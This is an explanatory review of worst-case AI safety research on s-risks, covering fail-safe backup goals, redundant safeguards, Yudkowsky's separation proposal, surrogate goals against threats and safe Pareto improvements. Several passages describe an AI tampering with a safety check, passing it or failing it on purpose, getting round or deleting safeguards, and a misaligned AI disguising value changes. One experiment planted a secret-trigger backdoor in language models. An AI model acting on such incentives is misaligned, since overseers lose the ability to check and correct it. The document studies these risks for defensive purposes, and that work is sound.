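Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* defines its subject as technical AI safety work focused on reducing s-risks. Alignment researchers try to design powerful AI that reliably pursues human values, while worst-case safety researchers try to design AI that reliably avoids s-risks, whatever else it does. Such an AI should not create large amounts of suffering as a means to its goals, and its conflicts with other AIs or with humans should not end in disaster.

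Fail-safe measures limit the damage if alignment fails. Worst-case AI safety also covers precautions for an AI that does share its builders' values, such as a surrogate goal to protect it from extortion.

Baumann thought preventing specific bad outcomes was probably easier than full alignment, but admitted that the hardest part might be getting any reliable guarantee about advanced AI. If so, preventing s-risks could be almost as hard as alignment. Baumann also expected the work to stay neglected, because companies have a commercial reason to make AI do what its users want but no similar reason to take precautions against s-risks.

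### Backup goals and models that fail less badly

Gloor's 2016 report had proposed giving an AI a simpler, less ambitious goal that takes over if the main one fails a safety check. Baumann's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* credits Oesterheld with a paper on the same idea in terms of utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much an agent wants it. The AI has a main function, U₁, and a cautious backup, U₂:

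- If U₁ passes the check, the AI maximizes U₁.
- If U₁ fails the check, the AI maximizes U₂.

Writing both rules into a single function might remove the AI's reason to delete the backup, because the backup is part of its goal. But the AI may still have a reason to tamper with the check. If it expects to score 100 under U₁ and 10 under the backup, U₂, it gains 90 by passing a check it ought to fail. If it expects a higher score under U₂, it has a reason to fail on purpose. Designers would have to make sure the AI gained nothing by changing the result.

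The choice of backup goal matters too. Sotala and Gloor warned that if the backup goal were to reduce suffering, other superintelligences could create suffering to coerce the AI. Baumann suggested making the backup goal risk-averse, so that the AI would prefer compromise to conflict.

A related idea has since been tested on language models. In the talk *Plan B*, Stastny (2025) described an attempt at the Center on Long-Term Risk to make misaligned models fail less severely. The researchers first trained models to give useful answers to harmful requests when a secret trigger appeared in the prompt, and to refuse otherwise. They then trained the models, on prompts without the trigger, to prefer a refusal to a useless answer and a useless answer to a useful one.

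When the trigger came back, the models gave far fewer highly harmful answers, whereas ordinary training to refuse had barely changed their behaviour. The team found this in three models, with about 8, 22 and 32 billion parameters. As a side effect, the models refused less often in general, although their extra answers were rarely useful. A colleague suggested a control in which the models learned to prefer an ordinary refusal over a refusal in German, and a German refusal over a harmful answer. Stastny expected this to work well too, "for a stupid reason": models change a great deal when they learn to produce text they would otherwise be unlikely to write. Some of the original effect may therefore have come from disrupting the hidden behaviour rather than from teaching the models a milder way to fail.

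This closely resembles Gloor's fail-safe measures, because it aims to improve what a model does after alignment has failed. But the models had no backup goal, and the experiment concerned harmful instructions rather than suffering. Stastny was also unsure which properties would make a misaligned AI less dangerous, including whether its values should have diminishing returns to resources, as a paperclip protector's do.

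### Redundant safeguards, detectors and test environments

Baumann's other proposals borrow from engineering, where critical systems have several protections in case one fails. An AI might have a rule against causing suffering, a separate neural network that shuts it down before it causes any, and a requirement to ask humans before creating new sentient beings. If five safeguards each had an independent 20 per cent chance of failing, all five would fail about one time in 3,000. However, a superintelligence with a reason to get around one of them would probably have a reason to get around the others, so the failures would not be independent.

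Baumann accepted that the AI must have no incentive to remove its safeguards, and that nobody had a rigorous way to ensure this. Developers could make avoiding suffering part of the AI's goal, but if its other goals can have unlimited value, no finite penalty for suffering is certain to outweigh them. They could also set tripwires, which shut the AI down if it takes a tempting opportunity to do something forbidden.

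Under another proposal, one team of AIs would try to persuade a human judge to accept a plan, and another would look for flaws in it. Baumann wanted a third team to argue specifically that the plan could lead to an s-risk.

Many of these safeguards need some way to recognise suffering. Baumann pointed to a system that Cambridge researchers had built to assess pain in sheep, and suggested studying how well machine learning could detect suffering in images or text. Such detection might help with animals and people, but a suffering subroutine might have no face and write no text. A formal definition of suffering would be more useful, but writing one would require settling the questions about consciousness that make subroutines hard to assess.

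Benign test environments address the risk that an AI escapes during testing. Gloor had suggested giving experimental systems "dummy goals" that are easy to program, interesting enough to measure progress, and fairly harmless if the AI unexpectedly becomes superintelligent. Baumann added that tests might avoid requiring an AI to model other minds, since both mind crime and extortion depend on that ability. This would be hard with language models, which learn a good deal about human minds from human writing before anyone tests them.

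### Yudkowsky's separation proposal

In Arbital's *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed keeping AI designs far from any design that would cause something worse than extinction. A "hyperexistential" risk is the risk of an outcome worse than an AI quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips.

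Suppose an AI contains a perfect description of human values, V, and tries to maximize it. If an error flips the sign, the AI maximizes −V instead, and so seeks out exactly what humans hate most. With invented scores, the alternative is an AI with a limited task, whose designers give extinction and torture the same bad score:

| Outcome | V | −V | Task | −Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | 100 | −100 | 1 | −1 |
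| Everyone dead, universe full of paperclips | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Universe full of torture | −100 | 100 | −1 | 1 |

If its goals were reversed, an AI with full human values would prefer torture to everything else. A task AI with reversed goals would still be a disaster, but it would have no reason to prefer torture to paperclips. An extortionist could also learn less about what humans most fear from a task AI than from one with full human values.

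DiGiovanni describes a sign error that occurred at OpenAI. The company was training a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but a bug made it maximize them instead. The incident did little harm, but it shows that competent engineers can miss such a mistake.

Arbital considers a simpler fix, which changes the AI's goal from V to V + W, where W is a harmless decoy. W would make a certain meaningless string of characters on a piece of paper the worst possible outcome, so an AI with its sign flipped would cover the universe in paper instead of torturing anyone. But a sufficiently intelligent AI would notice that the only reason anyone might create such papers was that its own goals mentioned them, and it would leave W out of any successor it built. A better decoy would be something that happens occasionally anyway, with a penalty small enough that the AI would not neglect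 everything else to prevent it.

Separation can't protect against ordinary extinction, because any AI powerful enough to save the world is close to one that could destroy it. Separation is more promising against the worst outcomes, because there are far fewer of them.

Readers of the page raised two good objections. The first was that an AI that doesn't distinguish death from worse fates won't choose the lesser evil if it has to pick between them, and would not help a severely ill person who wants to die. The second was that it is hard to learn what people value without learning what they want to avoid, since valuing something means preferring it to something else.

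The proposal also conflicts with some of Baumann's proposals. A strong "never cause suffering" term or a precise definition of suffering would help an AI avoid suffering if the design worked as intended. But if the sign of the AI's goal flipped, the AI could use the same term or definition to maximize suffering. A detector that can only shut the AI down seems safer, because it doesn't need to be part of the AI's goals.

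### Whether alignment already covers s-risks

Baumann had written that it would be "a striking coincidence" if alignment work were also the most effective way to reduce s-risks. A commenter under the introduction disagreed, arguing that methods for giving an AI one goal might work just as well for another, just as Google uses the same algorithms to answer unrelated queries. Baumann replied that this was true in principle, but that in practice people would align AI with human values or some economic goal, not with reducing s-risks.

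Another commenter accepted the point about algorithms but argued that the worst failures would never arise if nobody tried to align AI. In this view, the danger came from near misses, in which alignment succeeds in some respects and fails in others. Baumann was not convinced, because a completely misaligned AI could also create suffering subroutines or fight with aligned AIs. He also thought it unclear whether additional alignment work would make near misses more likely, since people were already working on alignment.

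The answer probably depends on the type of alignment work. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that AI ends up with roughly human values, and that 20 per cent of such AIs have a disastrous flaw. The chance of a near miss is then 10 per cent. Work that raises the chance of roughly human values to 60 per cent without making flaws rarer increases the chance of a near miss to 12 per cent, although it also makes uncontrolled AI less likely. Work that instead halves the share of flawed AIs reduces the chance of a near miss to 5 per cent.

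DiGiovanni gives two further reasons why alignment might not reduce s-risks. An AI with ordinary human values might prioritize spreading sentient life and do little about the suffering in it, and better control over AI would help malevolent people who got hold of it.

The commenter who worried about partial success was almost certainly Gloor, because the commenter refers to the proposals in the 2016 report as ideas "I suggested", and Gloor was the report's sole author. Gloor now considered most of them inapplicable and "way too 'clumsy'" compared with the most promising approaches to alignment, and disliked many of the ideas in Baumann's list for similar reasons. The report's subtitle originally included the claim that fail-safe measures "might be our top intervention", but in the Center on Long-Term Risk's later reissue it is only "In favor of 'fail-safe' measures".

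Gloor still saw promise in using AI for limited but decisive tasks without fully specifying human values, an approach close to Yudkowsky's proposal. The other priorities were research on surrogate goals and on bargaining, threats and the decision theory behind them.

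## Cooperation, threats and surrogate goals

Some agential s-risks would begin as threats. If a victim refuses to give in, an AI may carry out its threat so that future victims take its threats seriously. FRI's researchers therefore studied how agents with different goals could cooperate, and how to make threats less harmful when cooperation fails.

### Cooperation without contact

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) concerns cooperation between agents who can never meet. It borrows a game from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in which 20 players each choose in private whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives every other player $2, while a player who defects receives $5. Each player gets $5 more by defecting, whatever the others do. But if all 20 defect, each gets $5, compared with $38 (19 × $2) if all 20 cooperate.

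If the players think alike, someone who decides to cooperate has reason to expect the others to cooperate too. The players don't have to be identical. Cooperating pays if it is evidence that each of the other 19 is at least 14 percentage points more likely to cooperate, since 0.14 × $38 is more than $5.

Oesterheld applied this reasoning to a universe, or multiverse, large enough to contain many other civilisations. Some of their members presumably reason much as people do here, but value different things and care about what happens far away. Suppose someone who only wants to reduce suffering can either reduce it by one unit or produce 100 units of what distant agents value. Choosing the 100 units is evidence that those agents, facing similar choices, will help people who want to reduce suffering.

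The main objection is that a person's choice can be evidence of what distant strangers will do without influencing them. According to causal decision theory, people should judge an action only by its effects, and nothing anyone does on Earth affects strangers beyond the reach of any signal. Oesterheld rejected this theory, but acknowledged that specialists are especially likely to accept its answer to Newcomb's problem, the best-known test case.

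The correlations might also be very weak. Oesterheld replied that large numbers of agents can make up for this. If one person's cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion agents cooperates by 1 percentage point, about 10 million more of them will cooperate. This only helps if the correlation extends to agents with different values, because close copies would pursue the same goals anyway. The idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, and it is not a current priority, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the topic.

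### Alice, Bob and the platinum sphere

Threats between agents who can interact call for a more practical approach. Oesterheld proposed one in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term "surrogate goal" for it in a 2017 blog post, according to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a list of research on the subject by the Center on Long-Term Risk.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagined Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive. Bob can threaten to kill her unless she pays. To protect herself, Alice changes her goals so that she also strongly wants to prevent a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across from existing. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay, because she now finds the sphere horrifying. But if she refuses and Bob carries out his threat, he makes the sphere rather than killing her.

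Alice loses as much money to extortion as before, so she would need other defences against it. People also can't easily change what they care about, but Baumann had AI systems in mind. An AI that controls valuable resources and has learned human preferences would be an obvious target for extortionists who threaten to kill people.

For this to work, the new goal must not interfere with the old ones. Platinum spheres of that size almost never occur, so Alice can ignore them in daily life. Alternatively, she could care about them only when somebody makes one as a threat, but then she needs a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary trade.

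The surrogate must also be orthogonal to the original goal, meaning that harming one doesn't harm the other. "Prevent murder" would fail, because a death threat would target both goals. Even with the sphere, Bob might threaten both goals to strengthen his threat. Baumann suggested treating larger spheres as worse, so that Bob would threaten a bigger sphere rather than add a death threat.

Bob must also believe that the change is real. If he thinks it is a ruse, he will threaten Alice's life, which leaves her no worse off than before. Once she has changed, she has a reason to keep quiet about spheres, so announcing the change beforehand is easier. AI systems might make such a change believable by letting others inspect or simulate them.

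Finally, the surrogate goal should be threatener-neutral, making threats neither more nor less attractive. If spheres are harder to threaten than lives, Bob loses out and may punish Alice by targeting her original goals, to discourage such tricks. If spheres are easier to threaten, Alice invites more extortion. Even a change in the price of platinum could shift the balance.

Meeting some of these conditions makes others harder to meet. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann pointed out that people learn what others care about mainly from their actions. If Alice never uses any resources to prevent spheres, Bob has little reason to think she minds them. She could devote a few resources to preventing them to convince him, but that would interfere with her other goals.

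Threats can also have effects that a surrogate doesn't reproduce. The longer version of *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* notes that a punch may knock someone unconscious and stop them fighting back, which a harmless substitute can't easily do. A death threat against Alice also frightens her relatives, who don't care about spheres, so Bob might prefer it to a threat to make a sphere unless the whole family adopts matching surrogates.

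### The price of deflecting a threat

Neutrality is especially hard when Bob knows things that Alice doesn't, such as what he would lose from each threat. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem.

A threatener demands resources worth R. If the target refuses, the threatener can back down, which leaves both with 0, or carry out the threat, which costs the target T. The threatener's own payoff from carrying it out is θ, which only the threatener knows. It is usually negative, but a reputation for toughness can make it positive. The threatener follows through only if θ is at least 0, so the target should give in if

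R < P(θ ≥ 0) × T.

If T is 100 and there is a 10 per cent chance that θ is at least 0, the target should pay any demand below 10.

With a surrogate goal there are two possible threats. Let θO be the threatener's payoff from harming the original goal, and θS the payoff from harming the surrogate. The threatener chooses the surrogate if θS is greater than θO. If p is the probability that the threatener carries out the threat, the target gains

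p × T × P(θS > θO).

But a threat that costs less to carry out also puts the threatener in a stronger bargaining position. Baumann used the Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule for dividing the benefits of a deal. Under this rule the target pays α(T − C)/2, where C is the threatener's cost and α, between 0 and 1, measures how credible the threat is. Every unit taken off C therefore costs the target α/2, and the average loss is

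α × E[(θS − θO)⁺] / 2.

The plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero, because the threatener then sticks with the original goal.

For example, suppose that T = 100, p = 0.1 and α = 1. Both payoffs follow independent normal distributions with a variance of 1, and θS is higher than θO by μ on average:

| μ | Chance of deflecting the threat | Gain | Bargaining loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
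| 0 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.28 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 92% | 9.2 | 1.03 | 8.2 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 10.0 | 2.00 | 8.0 |

Alice can deflect nearly every threat by making the surrogate a more tempting target, but this leaves her worse off in every negotiation. Beyond a certain point, she loses more in negotiations than she gains from the extra protection. If T were 1 instead of 100, the gain at μ = 0 would be only 0.05, less than the loss of 0.28, so she would do better without that surrogate.

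The trade-off therefore looks best for the worst threats, the ones that matter for s-risks. The model favors surrogate goals, though, because it assumes that the threatener fully believes in the surrogate and leaves out the new threateners whom an easier target would attract.

### Would the agent stick to the plan?

Yudkowsky independently considered a similar decoy in his separation proposal, but an AI would have a reason to remove it, as noted on Arbital. Alice might likewise remove her fear of spheres. She might also protect herself from threats about spheres in the same way, perhaps by learning to fear copper cubes instead.

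Baumann replied that Alice could also care about keeping her new goals, but said it was unclear how to build this in, since she might later discover good reasons to change them. He added that some agents would not need to change their goals. An agent that follows updateless decision theory acts on whichever policy would have looked best in advance, and that policy might include taking threats about spheres seriously.

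Alice seems to have little reason to delete the fear, because Bob would then go back to threatening her life, which she still values. Copper cubes are the bigger problem, and Baumann's first reply works only if someone finds a way to make the commitment binding.

In 2021 the researcher Vojtech Kovarik raised a different problem, which is that people who know that threats have become harmless have a reason to resist them more often. In his example, bandits rob caravans, and a merchant promises that the caravan will treat unarmed bandits exactly as it would treat armed ones. Let ε be the share of bandits who still bring weapons. The merchant's average payoffs are then:

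- 9(1 − ε) − 2ε if the caravan always resists
- 4(1 − ε) + 3ε if it always gives in

Resisting becomes more profitable for the merchants once more than half of the bandits come unarmed. Bandits who foresee this will keep their weapons. The merchants can shift toward resisting without intending to, because those who happen to send tougher caravans will make more money and gradually replace the others.

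Oesterheld answered that he and Baumann already knew about this problem, and that the necessary conditions weren't so unrealistic. An AI that immediately changes its own goals will make all its later decisions with the new goals. Two people in a dispute could also send lawyers and pay them according to how well they do in a harmless version of the conflict. The lawyers would then have a strong incentive to treat that version as real, even if their clients begged them to be tougher. Oesterheld conceded that the clients might hire more aggressive lawyers in the first place.

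In the same discussion, another researcher argued that the merchant should promise to resist only as often as the caravan would have if unarmed robbery had never been an option. Kovarik agreed that this would work but couldn't see how anyone would make such a promise, except perhaps a very powerful AI. His objection is strongest when many owners choose and replace their AIs over time, and weaker for a single AI that has its surrogate goal before it starts bargaining.

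### Safe Pareto improvements

In January 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk published *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a broader plan for preventing conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. The plan draws on game theory, international relations and machine learning, and includes surrogate goals among the topics to study.

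Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer generalised surrogate goals in a 2022 paper on safe Pareto improvements. A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if this holds no matter how the parties would otherwise have bargained, so they don't need to agree on who would have won.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. If both drivers expect the other to swerve, neither will accept a coin toss to decide who wins. But both can accept a new game with these payoffs:

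| Outcome | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This doesn't change which choice is better against any opponent, so the drivers should play as they would have before, and neither can end up worse off.

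The extra value comes from an option to concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second nothing. The second driver would never choose it without an agreement, but the two can agree in advance to use it and have the first driver hand over part of the 8. If both choose to dare, they draw lots, crashing with a probability of 5/12 and swerving otherwise. A lottery that never led to a crash would do less harm, but it would also make daring safer and so change how they play.

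This construction requires binding agreements and a way to transfer value. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that, in randomly generated games, allowing these transfers made safe improvements larger and much more common.

DiGiovanni and Clifton described another approach, renegotiation, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). Each side uses a computer program that bargains as it would have anyway. If the programs fail to agree and both allow renegotiation, they replace the harmful outcome with one that is better for both. For instance, two AIs might honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one, although they would have to make sure that nobody in the simulation could suffer.

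### Losing the option by mistake

In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center's 2026 plan, DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs will probably use these methods without any special effort. The worry is "lock-out", in which people or early AIs accidentally make the methods impossible or unattractive. For example, two AIs might each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource before either learns what the other has done.

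Forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval is a sensible precaution, but it could cause lock-out. If a war between AIs killed all humans, nobody could approve a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult any humans. Developers would have to word it carefully, since a misaligned AI could try to pass off other changes to its values as surrogate goals.

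AIs could also remove each other's reasons to join the scheme. Suppose an AI demands 60 per cent whether or not its opponent joins, but would have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known from the start that the opponent would refuse. As in Kovarik's problem, the prospect of a harmless conflict has raised the demand. The Center's researchers have not settled whether opponents would cooperate with such an AI. If they wouldn't, developers may need to install surrogate goals before an AI makes any other bargaining commitments, so that whoever sets the demands still has something to lose.

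The Center plans to test whether language models endorse commitments that rule out safe Pareto improvements, and to advise AI companies on how to keep such improvements possible. It also hopes to have AI assistants work on some of the theoretical questions, although its researchers have found current models mostly poor at this kind of reasoning.

### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models can adopt a surrogate goal. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4 and chose burning money as the harmless threat. In one scenario, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its directory. The company threatens either to spend money spreading rumours about the restaurant, which would hurt the owner, or to burn the same sum, which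 would not. The goal was for a model to give in to the threat of burning money exactly as often as it normally gave in to the threat of spreading rumours.

The team tried four methods:

- **Prompting:** the instructions explain surrogate goals and tell the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training on example answers teaches the model to treat both threats alike.
- **Three steps:** one prompt detects a threat to burn money, a second rewrites it as an ordinary threat, and a third asks for a response to the rewritten version.
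- **Three steps with fine-tuning:** the same procedure, with a model specially trained to do the rewriting.

The team tested models including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all far less capable than those of late 2026, and fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. Fine-tuning came closest to the goal, as measured by the average squared difference in how often a model gave in. The three-step method was a close second, and prompting alone did much worse. GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite so many threats that the team had three-step results for only 55 of its 101 scenarios.

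The three-step method did best on side effects. These were tested in 1,216 further scenarios in which money might burn without anyone making a threat, and an AI with a badly installed surrogate goal might waste effort on saving it. The three-step method changed the models' choices by at most roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model. Fine-tuning changed them by about 9 points, and prompting by a little over 5 when the models wrote out their reasoning and more than 10 when they didn't. Prompting also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on standard ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. The other methods had little or no effect on them.

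Another advantage of the three-step method is that the final prompt doesn't reveal that the threat is harmless, so the model has no reason to resist more than usual. This answers Kovarik's objection within a single negotiation, but David could still choose a more stubborn model because he now has less to lose.

The experiment did not test whether threateners would believe in the surrogate goal or switch to burning money. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real restaurant owner might also answer the rumours with advertisements. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what the equivalent response to a threat to burn money would be.
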